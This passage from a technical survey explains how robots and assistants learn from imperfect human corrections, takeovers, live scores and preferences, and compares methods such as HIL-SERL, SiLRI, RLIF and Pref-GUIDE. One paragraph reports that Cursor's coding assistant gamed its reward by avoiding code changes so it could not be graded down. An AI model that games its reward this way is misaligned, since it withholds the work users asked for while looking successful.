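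Customer support has a similar problem. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that the available evidence fully supported only 74.8% of the factual claims in human operators' replies, so the researchers rewrote the replies before using them for imitation. In both cases the error is systematic, so more data of the same kind would not help. Using the edits as comparisons probably wouldn't solve the problem either, since the text with the unsupported fact would still be marked as preferred.

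### Users' reactions as a reward

The software company Cursor has tried something close to treating edits as costs with real users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training a coding assistant by reinforcement learning on users' responses to its work, with a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the share of its code changes that stayed in place rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%. The signal was noisy and needed large batches of data.

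The assistant also learned to avoid bad grades by asking clarifying questions when a change looked risky. Part of its reward came from the code it changed, and it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of requests on which it changed any code fell until the engineers noticed and altered the reward. A cost based on editing could create a similar incentive if it counted only the drafts a writing assistant chose to write.

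## Robot training with skilled and unskilled operators

A robot's operator can say directly whether an attempt succeeded, whereas Cursor's engineers had to infer how well the assistant had done from users' reactions. The operator can also take control when an attempt goes wrong. HG-DAgger learns only from these takeovers, by cloning what the operator does. Newer systems also use the success judgements. They differ mainly in how much they rely on the takeovers, which matters because operators vary in skill and even good ones make mistakes.

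### HIL-SERL: takeovers and a success signal

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, introduced HIL-SERL, which trains a robot arm in five steps:

1. An operator steers the arm to collect about 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one, which takes around five minutes. A classifier learns to tell them apart from camera images.
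2. She records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, and it earns a reward only when the classifier detects success.
4. If the robot gets stuck or heads for a state it can't recover from, she takes over with a 3D mouse and then hands back control.
5. The system stores every step in a *replay buffer*, a record of past experience that reinforcement learning reuses. It copies takeovers into a second buffer, which also holds the demonstrations, and draws half of each training batch from each buffer.

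The classifier is a simple reward model. A few minutes of human judgement about what counts as finished lets it score hours of practice.

The second buffer gives human steps more weight, because each takeover step is in both buffers. If the first holds 20,000 steps and the second 2,000, training draws each takeover step 11 times as often as a step the robot chose itself.

But HIL-SERL doesn't copy the takeovers. It learns the value Q(s, a) of each action by minimising

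(Q(s, a) − [r + γ Q(s′, a′)])²

where r is the reward, γ the discount factor, s′ the next state and a′ the action that the current policy would take there. The policy then moves towards actions with high values. A clumsy takeover can therefore show the learner a route to the reward without becoming the target. If γ is 0.97, succeeding ten steps sooner is worth 36% more, so the robot has a reason to find a quicker route than the operator's.

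The success signal and the takeovers depend on each other, because a robot that never completes the task never receives the reward it needs to learn from. When Luo and colleagues removed both demonstrations and takeovers, the robot failed every trial on three test tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it flipped an object in a pan every time, but it inserted a memory card in only 48% of trials and never fitted a car dashboard panel. The full system succeeded in every trial on all three tasks.

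Across 12 tasks and subtasks, with 100 trials of each, HIL-SERL succeeded 100% of the time, compared with an average of 49.7% for imitation. The imitation method on ten of them was HG-DAgger, which averaged 54% on those ten with as many episodes as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. HIL-SERL's policies were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per attempt compared with 9.6 for imitation. Training usually took 1 to 2.5 hours, but learning to fit a timing belt took six.

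The operator can still do harm through the classifier and through long takeovers. If the classifier mislabeled 1% of images as successes, and these errors were independent, 63% of failed 100-step attempts would earn a reward. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly taking over for long stretches that end in success, because the learner then overestimates the values of states, and training can become unstable.

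### SiLRI: copying the operator where she is consistent

HIL-SERL has no imitation term, so it may be slow to learn from good takeovers, while HG-DAgger copies even bad ones. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, tried to avoid both problems with SiLRI, which adjusts the amount of imitation from state to state.

They began with 20 demonstrations of hanging a decorative Chinese knot on a hook. The operators' movements were similar from one demonstration to the next while picking up the knot, but varied widely where the task required precision. SiLRI fits a bell curve to the human actions in each state, with mean β(s) and standard deviation σ(s). It trains the policy π by minimising the average over states of

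[−Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − β(s)‖²] / (1 + λ(s))

The first term favours actions with a high learned value, and the second pulls the policy towards the operator's average action. The weight λ(s) sets the balance, so imitation gets 75% of the total weight when λ(s) is 3 and 23% when it is 0.3.

A separate network learns λ(s). It raises the weight in states where

‖π(s) − β(s)‖² > 6σ(s) + 0.1

and lowers it towards zero elsewhere. (The 6 is the number of directions in which the arm can move or turn.) Suppose the squared distance between the policy's action and the operator's average is 0.7. If σ is 0.05, as it might be when she grasps the knot, the tolerance is 0.4, so the pull towards her action grows. If σ is 0.2 near the hook, the tolerance is 1.3, and the learned values take over.

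This rule protects the policy from random error but not from systematic error. An operator who always approaches the hook from the wrong side has a small σ, so SiLRI steadily increases the pull towards her mistake until the policy comes within the tolerance. If another operator alternates between two good approaches, her σ is large, and SiLRI treats her as unreliable.

### Eight tasks on real robots

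Zhao and colleagues trained policies for eight tasks, including opening a cabinet, folding a rag and inserting a USB plug. Each training run lasted 40 to 65 minutes, and the same person operated the robot for every method on a given task. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot completed the task without help.

HG-DAgger did best in the first ten minutes. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the size of the workspace. Objects could be up to 30 cm away along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier studies, and the arm could rotate freely, so reinforcement learning had much more to explore.

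But HG-DAgger often lost its lead. On the knot task, its success rate during training dropped to 40% as more poor takeovers entered the data, while SiLRI reached a steady 100% after an hour.

The researchers then tested the finished policies on four tasks, first under normal conditions and then moving the object during each attempt. The table gives success rates for both conditions, with 15 trials per condition. ConRFT fine-tunes a pretrained robot model by reinforcement learning with a fixed amount of imitation.

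| Method | Close a bin | Push-T | Hang a knot | Pick up a spoon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HG-DAgger | 93% → 7% | 53% → 27% | 53% → 27% | 87% → 27% |
| HIL-SERL | 93% → 33% | 27% → 20% | 0% → 0% | 47% → 27% |
| ConRFT | 100% → 47% | 47% → 27% | 0% → 0% | 87% → 60% |
| SiLRI | 100% → 93% | 67% → 47% | 100% → 53% | 87% → 80% |

HG-DAgger fell from 14 successes to 1 on the bin task, a drop far too large to be chance. On Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, SiLRI succeeded in only two more trials than HG-DAgger without disturbances.

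HIL-SERL, which used reinforcement learning alone, never hung the knot and did no better than HG-DAgger on any of the four undisturbed tasks. SiLRI's weakness under disturbance came partly from imitation. Most of its failures on the disturbed knot task occurred because the gripper, which SiLRI controlled by simple cloning, didn't close.

Removing parts of SiLRI on the bin task gave similar results. Without the learned values, performance fell sharply. Without imitation, the robot reached about the same level 13 minutes later. With λ fixed at 0.5, the robot learned quickly at first but got worse as poor takeovers accumulated. The last result doesn't prove that the weight has to depend on the state. The average weight in the full system also fell over time, from above 1 to about 0.3, so a single weight that declined on a schedule might have worked as well.

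### The effect of operator skill

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of skill directly by having two people train robots on Push-T. The skilled operator completed the task in 99 steps on average, and the unskilled one in 125. After about an hour of training, the success rate across the two operators averaged about 63% for HG-DAgger and 74% for SiLRI. HG-DAgger's range went as low as about 40%, while SiLRI's results varied less.

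This fits the idea that SiLRI depends less on operator skill, but the evidence is weak. Each operator trained each method only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of skill from normal variation between training runs. Speed is also only a partial measure of skill, because an operator can move efficiently and still take over at unhelpful moments.

The timing of the operator's interventions mattered a lot, especially for HIL-SERL and ConRFT, so Zhao and colleagues wrote rules for it. The operator completes the first three to five episodes herself. When the robot later strays badly, she lets it continue until time runs out. If it strays twice at the same place, she steps in earlier on the next attempt, and after five failures in a row she gives another full demonstration. They admit that nobody can follow these rules strictly.

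A person's judgement of when to step in can vary even when they watch the same robot failure again. In *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked two operators to watch each of 100 videos of robot failures five times and mark when they would take over. For both operators, more than half of the takeovers differed in timing by over a third of a second. For one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

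GAINS penalises the robot for the step just before a takeover, so inconsistently timed takeovers make the rewards inconsistent. GAINS therefore learns the whole range of returns each action might lead to, and ignores the best outcomes when choosing between actions. Suppose one action returns 10 half the time and −1 otherwise, and another always returns 4. The first has the higher average, 4.5, but its average over the worst 70% of outcomes is only 2.1, so GAINS picks the second.

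On two real-world tasks, GAINS reached over 90% success in 35 to 60 minutes. In simulation, it clearly beat the other methods at arranging boxes and straightening a rope. People chose when to take over in these simulations, but trained programs supplied the corrective actions. For the box and rope tasks, the researchers had trained those programs with GAINS. On two easier tasks, a method that imitates actions in proportion to their estimated advantage did about as well as GAINS and learned faster. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the programs' corrections were reliable.

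Some tasks may not need a human operator. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the operator with rules that steer the robot back to a single recorded demonstration when it strays or gets stuck. On five of six tasks, this method reached 100% success at least as quickly as HIL-SERL with a human operator. However, the robot started from the same position every time in that comparison, which makes a single recorded path more useful than it would be if the starting position varied.

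### Copying only the better action

SiLRI evaluates an operator by the spread of her actions. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, compare learned values instead. For each stored state, their method compares the value of the stored action with that of the action the current policy would take, and trains the policy to imitate the one with the higher value. If the operator's action has a value of 0.6 and the policy's has 0.5, the policy moves towards hers. Once the policy's own action reaches 0.7, it no longer imitates hers. The method doesn't need labels showing which stored actions came from a person.

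On a real USB insertion task, Wang and Wang's method reached 99% success in 30 minutes, while HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. The original HIL-SERL experiments took 2.5 hours on a similar task, so the size of the gap may depend on the set-up. Wang and Wang list tests of the separate components as future work, so it isn't yet clear how much the selection rule contributes.

The rule is reliable only if the values it compares are accurate, and Wang and Wang learn these values from the total reward that followed each stored action. Suppose a learner in the corridor turns left in cell 4, and an operator takes over in cell 3 and guides it to the goal. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, the left turn gets a value of 0.48, although the learner might never have reached the goal without the operator's help.

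Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *ReF-HIL* and address it by ranking the robot's last few actions before a takeover below the action that a policy trained on successful human runs would choose. They also use those runs to set a minimum for the learned value of that reference action. The minimum matters most early in training, before the robot's own successes have raised the values of the steps that lead to them.

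ReF-HIL uses human actions to define a region, which it calls a fence, instead of a target. A network learns how densely human actions cluster around each possible action, and the fence includes every action with at least 90% of the density at the reference action. Training pulls the policy back when it leaves the fence, but within the fence the policy follows the learned values with no penalty for differing from the operator. Varied human actions spread out the density and widen the fence, so the robot has more freedom where people are inconsistent.

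Luo and colleagues tested whether adding imitation inside the fence would help on a cable-routing task. After about 70 minutes, the policy with it succeeded 45% of the time and the policy without it 90%, based on one training run each. But the fence doesn't always help. On a gear-assembly task, removing it raised success from 95% to 100% and halved the average episode length.

### A different ranking in another laboratory

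The *ReF-HIL* experiments also provide an outside test of the earlier methods. The researchers adapted the public code for HG-DAgger, HIL-SERL and SiLRI to their own robot and tested each finished policy on 60 episodes per task.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI | ReF-HIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push-T | 87% | 17% | 55% | 100% |
| Unscrewing a cap | 77% | 2% | 37% | 100% |
| Assembling gears | 38% | 7% | 10% | 95% |
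| Inserting a plug | 5% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| Routing two cables | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% |

HG-DAgger outperformed both HIL-SERL and SiLRI on every task, which reverses the result that SiLRI's developers reported for Push-T. Each new method beat its rivals in its own developers' tests, perhaps because they know best how to tune it. Training time may also explain part of the reversal. ReF-HIL needed 18 to 63 minutes to reach 90% success, whereas HIL-SERL's original results mostly took one to two and a half hours in a smaller workspace. The operators in this laboratory may also have given better corrections, which would favour imitation, but the researchers didn't measure operator skill.

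Imitation learns quickly from good takeovers, while reinforcement learning can overcome poor ones, but only if the robot has enough time to find out which actions work. Together, the experiments don't support a fixed ranking of the two methods.

### Corrections in large robot models

HIL-SERL and SiLRI train a new policy for each task. Many robotics groups now start from a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Such a model can already do part of the task, so it has less to learn from takeovers, and poor takeovers can do more harm to its performance.

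In *BEE* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the starting model plugged in a phone charger in 90% of attempts. Further training with DAgger on an operator's corrections lowered the success rate to 63%, while BEE, which extends SiLRI's idea, raised it to 100%. BEE measures the operator's consistency separately for each direction of movement, because her corrections to the robot's arm varied about three times as much at some joints as at others. HIL-SERL and SiLRI, which learned their policies from scratch, never succeeded on the two tasks where the researchers tried them. Their training lasted only 45 episodes on one task and 90 on the other, and the operator was in control more than 90% of the time.

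The robotics company Physical Intelligence combined corrections and reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe a training method named RECAP:

1. The robot attempts a task, and people label each attempt as a success or a failure. On some attempts, an expert operator also takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from these labels to predict how many more steps the robot needs to succeed, with a large penalty for failure.
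3. The system uses these predictions to estimate the advantage of each action and labels it "positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "negative" otherwise.
4. The robot model trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as an extra input. In use, it receives the label "positive", which makes it produce the kind of action that earned that label.

Suppose the value function predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30. The robot has made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50, an advantage of +20. Had it predicted 60 instead, the advantage would be −10. In this way, one success label per attempt can separate efficient actions from wasteful ones throughout the attempt.

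Takeovers are an exception, because RECAP labels every action in them as positive. A slow takeover with an advantage of −10 therefore becomes an example to follow, as it would in HG-DAgger. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always give good corrections, but add that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality or improve subtle features such as speed. They use takeovers mainly to fix large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it wouldn't find alone, and leave finer improvements to reinforcement learning.

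Training on the robots' own attempts and the experts' corrections improved results on making espresso and folding varied laundry. Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations, successful completions per hour more than doubled and the failure rate roughly halved. For box assembly, each of two rounds used 600 attempts without takeovers and 360 with them. The rate of completed boxes fell after the first round but was double its starting value after the second.

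The researchers used no takeovers for folding T-shirts and shorts, and the completion rate still rose by 50% over two rounds of 300 attempts. In another test, also without takeovers, a robot that had often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down learned to fold it correctly 97% of the time. These robots could already fold clothes, so they succeeded often enough to learn from success labels alone. The HIL-SERL arm that started with neither demonstrations nor takeovers never succeeded often enough to learn this way.

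## Reading a takeover as a preference or a penalty

Suppose a self-driving car drifts towards a parked van, and the safety driver grabs the wheel and steers left. HG-DAgger stores her steering as an example to copy, but not the action she rejected, the moment she chose to step in, or the long stretch of driving she let pass before then. Other methods use some of this information, but they treat the takeover differently, so badly timed takeovers affect them differently.

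### Extending a preference into predicted states

A driver who steers early keeps the car well away from the van, so her recorded actions come from fairly safe positions. The learner gets no lesson about the positions closer to the van, where it may end up without her. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, predict those positions and apply her judgement to them. Their method, PPL, works as follows:

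1. The learner proposes an action, and a simple model predicts where the car would go if it repeated that action for ten steps, or one second. Dots on the screen show the path.
2. If the path looks bad, the person takes over for those ten steps.
3. At each step of the takeover, the system records her action a⁺ and the action a⁻ that the learner would have taken. It also predicts the next L states that would follow from repeating a⁻.
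4. It stores the preference "a⁺ over a⁻" for the current state and for each of the L predicted states.

The policy then trains on the loss

L(π) = − Σ log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s)) − Σ log π(a* | s)

The first sum runs over the stored preferences and resembles the DPO loss without a starting model. The second is behaviour cloning on the person's actions in the states she actually visited.

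Suppose the learner in the corridor is about to go left in cell 4, but the teacher takes over and goes right. With L = 3, the predicted states are cells 3, 2 and 1. One corrected step therefore teaches "right over left" in four cells, even if the policy is a table.

The cloning term stops the policy from overshooting. For a bell-curve policy of fixed width centred on μ, the difference log π(a⁺ | s) − log π(a⁻ | s) is proportional to

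(a⁺ − a⁻)(2μ − a⁺ − a⁻)

The policy satisfies the preference more strongly as its mean μ moves past the driver's action a⁺. If the rejected steering value was 0 and the driver chose 0.2, a policy centred on 0.8 satisfies the preference better than one centred on 0.2, even if it steers the car off the road. In driving tests with a simulated expert, PPL succeeded 81% of the time with both the cloning and preference terms, 42% with cloning alone and 4% with the preference term alone.

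### How far ahead to extend the label

Both actions in a stored pair come from the current state, because nobody knows what the driver would have done in the predicted ones. A gentle swerve that clears the van from 20 metres away is too weak from 5 metres, where she would probably brake. Cai and colleagues express the trade-off as a bound on how far the learner's expected return J(π) falls short of the person's:

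J(π_human) − J(π) = O(√(ε + δ_pref) + δ_dist)

Here ε is the training error on the preference loss. The term δ_dist measures how much the states in the preference data differ from those the learner visits, and δ_pref measures how much the stored pairs differ from the actions the person and the learner would actually take in those states. Predicting further ahead, with a larger L, covers more of the states the learner is heading toward, which lowers δ_dist but raises δ_pref. The bound doesn't specify which L to choose. In the driving task, performance peaked at L = 4, or 0.4 seconds, and got worse with longer predictions.

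This mismatch matters less for preferences than for examples. From 5 metres away, the gentle swerve is the wrong action, but it is still better than driving straight on. This may explain why, in the tests with a simulated expert, cloning the expert's action in the predicted states gave 36% success, less than cloning it in the real states alone.

### Driving and manipulation results

Five students with driving licences trained policies in heavy traffic in MetaDrive, a driving simulator. After 10,000 steps, which took 12 minutes, the PPL policies completed 76% of test drives, compared with 95% for people. The next-best method, PVP, trains the learner to rank human actions above its own, and its policies completed 46%. The students controlled the car for 2,900 steps with PPL and 4,900 with PVP. A policy cloned from 20,000 steps of human driving never completed a test drive.

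The other results come from simulated experts:

| Task | Expert's own success | PPL success | Expert steps for PPL | PVP success | Expert steps for PVP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 83% | 80% | 1,200 | 56% | 2,500 |
| Wiping a table | 84% | 80% | 200 | 58% | 2,300 |
| Fitting a nut on a peg | 60% | 51% | 48,000 | 35% | 49,000 |

In the simulated driving test, the same rule triggered takeovers for every method, so a better rule for when to step in can't explain PPL's lead. PPL also didn't need an accurate predictor. Its success rate fell only from 81% to 78% with a simplified car model that assumed all other traffic stood still. But Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows and performs the best correction, and they tested PPL only in simulation.

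### A correction as a set of acceptable actions

*From Action Labels to Sets* (Li, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2026) argues that cloning treats a correction as more precise than it is, while comparisons constrain the policy too little. A flexible policy network that clones noisy corrections can concentrate probability sharply on each one. If the network learns only from comparisons, it can rank every recorded pair correctly and still give most of its probability to bad actions that no one compared.

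Their method, CLIC, treats a correction as marking out a set of acceptable actions. If the robot's action was a_r and the person's was a_h, one version accepts every action a for which

‖a − a_h‖ ≤ (1 − ε) ‖a_r − a_h‖

where ε, between 0 and 1, controls the size of the set. Suppose the best speed for a gripper is 0.35. The robot moves at 0, and the teacher corrects this to 0.40. With ε = 0.5, speeds from 0.20 to 0.60 are acceptable. Later the robot moves at 0.25 and she corrects it to 0.37, which gives a narrower set from 0.31 to 0.43. Both sets contain the best speed, although neither correction was exactly right.

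CLIC trains the policy by multiplying the current probability of each action by a soft score for whether it lies in the set, then moving the policy towards the result. When a correction gives only a direction, such as "further left", CLIC uses a cone of actions that opens in that direction.

Li and colleagues used a scripted teacher on four simulated tasks. With accurate corrections, CLIC and a diffusion policy that cloned the corrections both succeeded at least about 95% of the time. When they added random noise to the corrections, the diffusion policy's success rate fell to 34%, while the circular and cone versions of CLIC stayed above 90%. When the teacher gave only directions, the cone version succeeded 93% of the time and the diffusion policy about 2%.

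The set has to suit the kind of correction. The circular version never succeeded when corrections gave only a direction, because a small circle around a small suggested step leaves out the best action. On one task, cones wider than 120 degrees worsened results when the corrections were accurate, and cones narrower than 90 degrees worsened them when the directions were off by 45 degrees.

PVP represented the pairwise methods, and with a flexible policy it failed completely on three of the four tasks even with accurate corrections. That doesn't show that PPL would fail too. PPL, which was not tested, has a cloning term and a simpler policy, and Li and colleagues' analysis shows that comparisons constrain a bell-curve policy fairly well.

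One task on a real robot arm was to push a T-shaped object into a U-shaped one. From ten difficult starting positions, CLIC succeeded eight times and the diffusion policy three times. The same arm, fitted with a hand, learned from occasional human directions to catch a moving ball, a task too fast for people to demonstrate with the available controls. It caught the ball on the first attempt 40% of the time and within two attempts every time.

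### Comparisons from before and after the takeover

CLIC and PPL learn nothing from the robot's behaviour before the takeover. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested whether that behaviour contains useful information. They used 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. A network learned from these corrections to score the arm's states as the person might.

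Wang and Fitzgerald built the comparisons from after the takeover by assuming that the corrected path was better than the robot's planned path at each of 30 matching points. They built those from before it by assuming that things got worse at every step until the person stepped in. They then used the scores to infer where the person wanted the object to go and to predict how soon she would take over.

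| Source of the comparisons | Error in inferring the goal (KL divergence) | Error in predicting the takeover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After the takeover | 0.073 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before the takeover | 0.159 | 0.94 seconds |

A corrected path ends where the person wants the object, so it shows the goal well. The path just before the takeover better shows what makes her step in. Combining the two did about as well on each test as using the better one alone, and it worked nearly as well for people whose corrections were not in the training data.

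The assumption of steady decline is crude, since a robot may do well for most of a run before it goes wrong. But a version in which the score rises and then drops did worse on both tests, with errors of 0.239 and 1.11 seconds.

Good forecasts of takeovers could let a robot ask for help before it makes a mistake. Existing methods such as Ensemble-DAgger and Thrifty-DAgger use measures such as the learner's uncertainty to decide when to ask, and they reached 36% and 45% success in the driving test with students. Wang and Fitzgerald's forecasts are not ready for this use. Every run in their data contained a takeover, so they tested only how well the forecasts predict when a person will step in, not whether she will. The researchers also didn't use the learned scores to train a robot.

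### The takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses the decision to intervene as the reward. The step just before a takeover gets a reward of −1, every other step gets 0, and reinforcement learning trains a policy to avoid takeovers. The person's actions go into the training data, but the learner is not trained to copy them. GAINS, the method tested with inconsistently timed takeovers, uses a similar penalty.

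In the earlier example of a car that enters a bend too fast, cloning taught only the recovery. Under RLIF with a discount factor of 0.99, continuing at full speed 30 steps before the penalised step has a value of −0.99³⁰, or about −0.74, while slowing down at that point has a value of 0 if it prevents the takeover. The car can therefore learn to slow down even though nobody demonstrated it.

The person has to recognise trouble but doesn't have to be good at fixing it. To test this, Luo and colleagues used simulated teachers for a two-legged walker and varied how well the teachers acted separately from how well they judged when to step in. The table gives the learner's score, where 100 is the score of a strong reference policy.

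| Teacher's own level | Poor judgement | Medium judgement | Good judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 110 | 79 | 86 | 109 |
| 20 | 34 | 67 | 103 |

A clumsy teacher with good judgement produced a better walker than a skilled teacher with poor judgement, though results with the skilled teacher varied by about 50 points. HG-DAgger scored 12 with the clumsy teacher. RLIF scored only 19 when that teacher took over at random moments.

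Luo and colleagues also proved that RLIF's guarantee is at least as good as DAgger's. But the proof assumes that the teacher's own behaviour would not trigger a takeover, so it has little bearing on a teacher who performs the task badly but judges it well. The evidence for that case comes from the simulations.

With a human operator and a real arm, RLIF learned to fit a peg into a tight hole in 20 minutes and succeeded in all 20 test trials. It also unfolded a cloth in 95% of trials. In both tasks, the robot began with five imperfect demonstrations. Starting with some competent behaviour probably matters, because a robot that stands still also earns a reward of 0 unless the operator takes over when it does so.

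### Late, early and needless takeovers

Suppose the corridor teacher steps in only when the learner reaches cell 1. RLIF penalises the step from cell 2 to cell 1, but turning left in cell 4 need not lead to a penalty because the learner can still turn back in time. Pacing between cells 4 and 5 forever is worth 0, the same as reaching the goal. If she steps in after every left turn, only walking straight to the goal avoids the penalty. PPL would learn only about cell 1 from the late takeover, because it predicts forwards from there and not back to the original mistake.

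*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) compares early and late takeovers on real robots. In its method, PHIL, the operator wears a headset that displays the arm's planned motion for the next 1.5 seconds, and she takes over if the plan looks wrong. While she is in control, the policy keeps making plans. The system pairs each rejected plan with the motion the robot actually made from the same position, so PHIL doesn't need to estimate what she would have done in a predicted state.

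For each task, the researchers collected five episodes with the preview and five without it. In the episodes without the preview, the operator stepped in when an error had happened or looked likely. The researchers also made a mixed set of two early episodes and three late ones. They trained a diffusion policy on each set, either by cloning or with PHIL's preference loss. The table gives success rates over 25 trials.

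| Task | Cloning: late | Cloning: early | Cloning: mixed | Preferences: late | Preferences: early | Preferences: mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Picking up a banana | 56% | 56% | 60% | 48% | 56% | 16% |
| Folding a towel | 48% | 40% | 52% | 36% | 68% | 20% |
| Putting a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 36% | 24% | 52% | 0% |
| Putting a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 60% | 16% | 40% | 12% |

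Preference training did better with early takeovers than with late ones on every task, while neither timing was consistently better for cloning. Cloning did best when trained on both together, but preference training's performance collapsed. The collapse is odd because late takeovers alone gave better results, and Jiang and colleagues don't explain it. Until someone does, an engineer who trains on preferences would be wise to keep early and late takeovers separate.

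Policies cloned from late takeovers also learned to make recovery movements when nothing had gone wrong. They made 214 of these movements over 120 successful runs, compared with 21 for policies cloned from early takeovers.

Some early takeovers are needless. PPL's preview assumes that the learner will repeat one action for a full second, so it can show a crash that the learner would have avoided.

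As the policy improves, false alarms make up a larger share of takeovers. The simulated teacher in RLIF was set to step in after about 95% of bad steps and 5% of good ones. With a teacher like this, 68% of takeovers follow a real mistake if one step in ten is bad, but only 16% do if one step in a hundred is bad.

RLIF can still work if the false alarms are spread evenly, because the average penalty is still 0.95 for a bad step and 0.05 for a good one. But if the operator makes a systematic error, such as always taking over near a wine glass, the robot will learn to avoid the glass even if its job is to pick it up. In PPL with L = 4, every needlessly corrected step adds five doubtful preferences.

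Needless takeovers are less of a problem for cloning if the teacher is good. In the walker task, HG-DAgger scored 54 when the teacher with a level of 110 stepped in only after large disagreements. It scored 113 when the same teacher took over at random and controlled 85% of the steps. With the clumsy teacher, random takeovers gave a score of 20, so the teacher's ability limited how much the extra data helped.

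### What not intervening means

Li and colleagues list as a limitation that CLIC, like HG-DAgger, learns nothing from the stretches where a person doesn't intervene. RLIF gives each step without an intervention a reward of 0, the highest available. PHIL treats handing back control as approval, so it excludes the plan displayed at that moment from the rejected plans.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine occasional corrections with a rough task reward. In states without a correction, the learner also trains on the action that a recent copy of its own network ranks highest. This keeps the policy stable and reduces the number of corrections it needs, but the learner can train on its own uncorrected mistakes.

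As with button presses, silence is good evidence only if the person is paying attention. With the simulated teacher above and one bad step in ten, 99.4% of uninterrupted steps are good. If the teacher looks away half the time, the figure drops to 94.4%, not much more than the 90% expected without a teacher. Silence is least reliable just before a late takeover, when the person has not yet reacted to a mistake. A method that treats every silent step as approved would then reinforce the actions that led to the takeover. RLIF partly avoids this by carrying the penalty back to earlier steps where a different action would have prevented the takeover.

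## Scores against comparisons: fifty human trainers and six simulated kinds of feedback

A system that collects feedback continuously doesn't have to interpret silence. In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) had 50 people watch an agent learn while holding a mouse pointer over a scale from −1 to 1, which gave a score about every half second. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) later turned those scores into comparisons, so the two methods can be compared on the same human judgements.

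### Live scores as rewards

The agents learned three tasks from images. In Find Treasure, the agent has 15 seconds to reach a treasure in a maze, and it sees only the parts it has explored. Hide-and-Seek replaces the treasure with an opponent that moves away. In both tasks, the agent loses 1 point for each step and gains 10 for success. In Bowling, the agent chooses where to release the ball and when and how to steer it, and gets a point for each pin it knocks down.

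The trainers had no experience with the tasks or the algorithms. They scored the agent for 5 minutes in Bowling and 10 minutes in each of the other tasks. GUIDE adds each score to the task's own reward, and reinforcement learning maximises the total. GUIDE assigns each score to what happened one second earlier, or two seconds earlier in Bowling, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. During this time, a second network learns to predict the scores, and it takes over the scoring when the trainer leaves.

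Treating praise as reward made the corridor learner pace back and forth forever. The step penalty prevents this in the maze tasks. Even the maximum score at every step only cancels the penalty, so wandering earns at most 0. In Bowling, the agent can't prolong the game to collect more praise, because a game always has ten rolls.

On the maze tasks, GUIDE's success rate was up to 30% higher than that of the same reinforcement learning algorithm without a trainer. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. GUIDE also beat a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions by up to 40 percentage points on the maze tasks across all 50 trainers. But that gap doesn't measure the benefit of continuous scores, because the Deep TAMER version also ignored future approval and didn't learn from the task's reward.

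Before the experiment, the trainers took six short cognitive tests, such as rotating shapes in their heads. Those with higher test scores tended to train better agents (p = 0.001), though the paper's correlation coefficient of 7.522 must be a mistake, because a correlation can't exceed 1. Both studies report separate results for the 15 trainers with the highest test scores, who were not chosen by the quality of their feedback.

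### How short windows remove drift

People's scores depend on the agent's earlier behavior, as the virtual-dog experiment showed. In a search task, a trainer may at first reward any exploring and later expect the agent to head for the target. To look for such changes, Ji and Chen used a pretrained image network to find clips that looked nearly identical but were at least 100 steps apart. The scores for these clips often differed greatly. But a trainer who moved the mouse carelessly would produce the same pattern, so this is evidence of inconsistent scoring, not specifically of drift in the trainer's standards.

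To see the harm that drift can do, write a score as

f = q + b

where q is the quality of the behaviour and b is the trainer's leniency at that moment. Suppose b falls steadily from 0.35 to −0.35 over eight minutes. A clip of quality 0.1 then gets 0.45 at the start, and a better clip of quality 0.3 gets −0.05 at the end. A network that learns to predict these scores will rank the worse clip higher.

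If both clips occur within five seconds of each other, subtracting one score from the other removes nearly all of the drift:

f_A − f_B = (q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B)

The difference in quality is 0.2, while leniency changes by only about 0.007 in five seconds.

Pref-GUIDE therefore compares clips only within a moving window of ten consecutive scores, which covers about five seconds. The clip with the higher score is treated as preferred. If the scores differ by less than 5% of the range (0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1), the pair counts as a tie, which stops tiny mouse movements from becoming preferences. Pref-GUIDE then trains a Bradley–Terry reward model on the comparisons.

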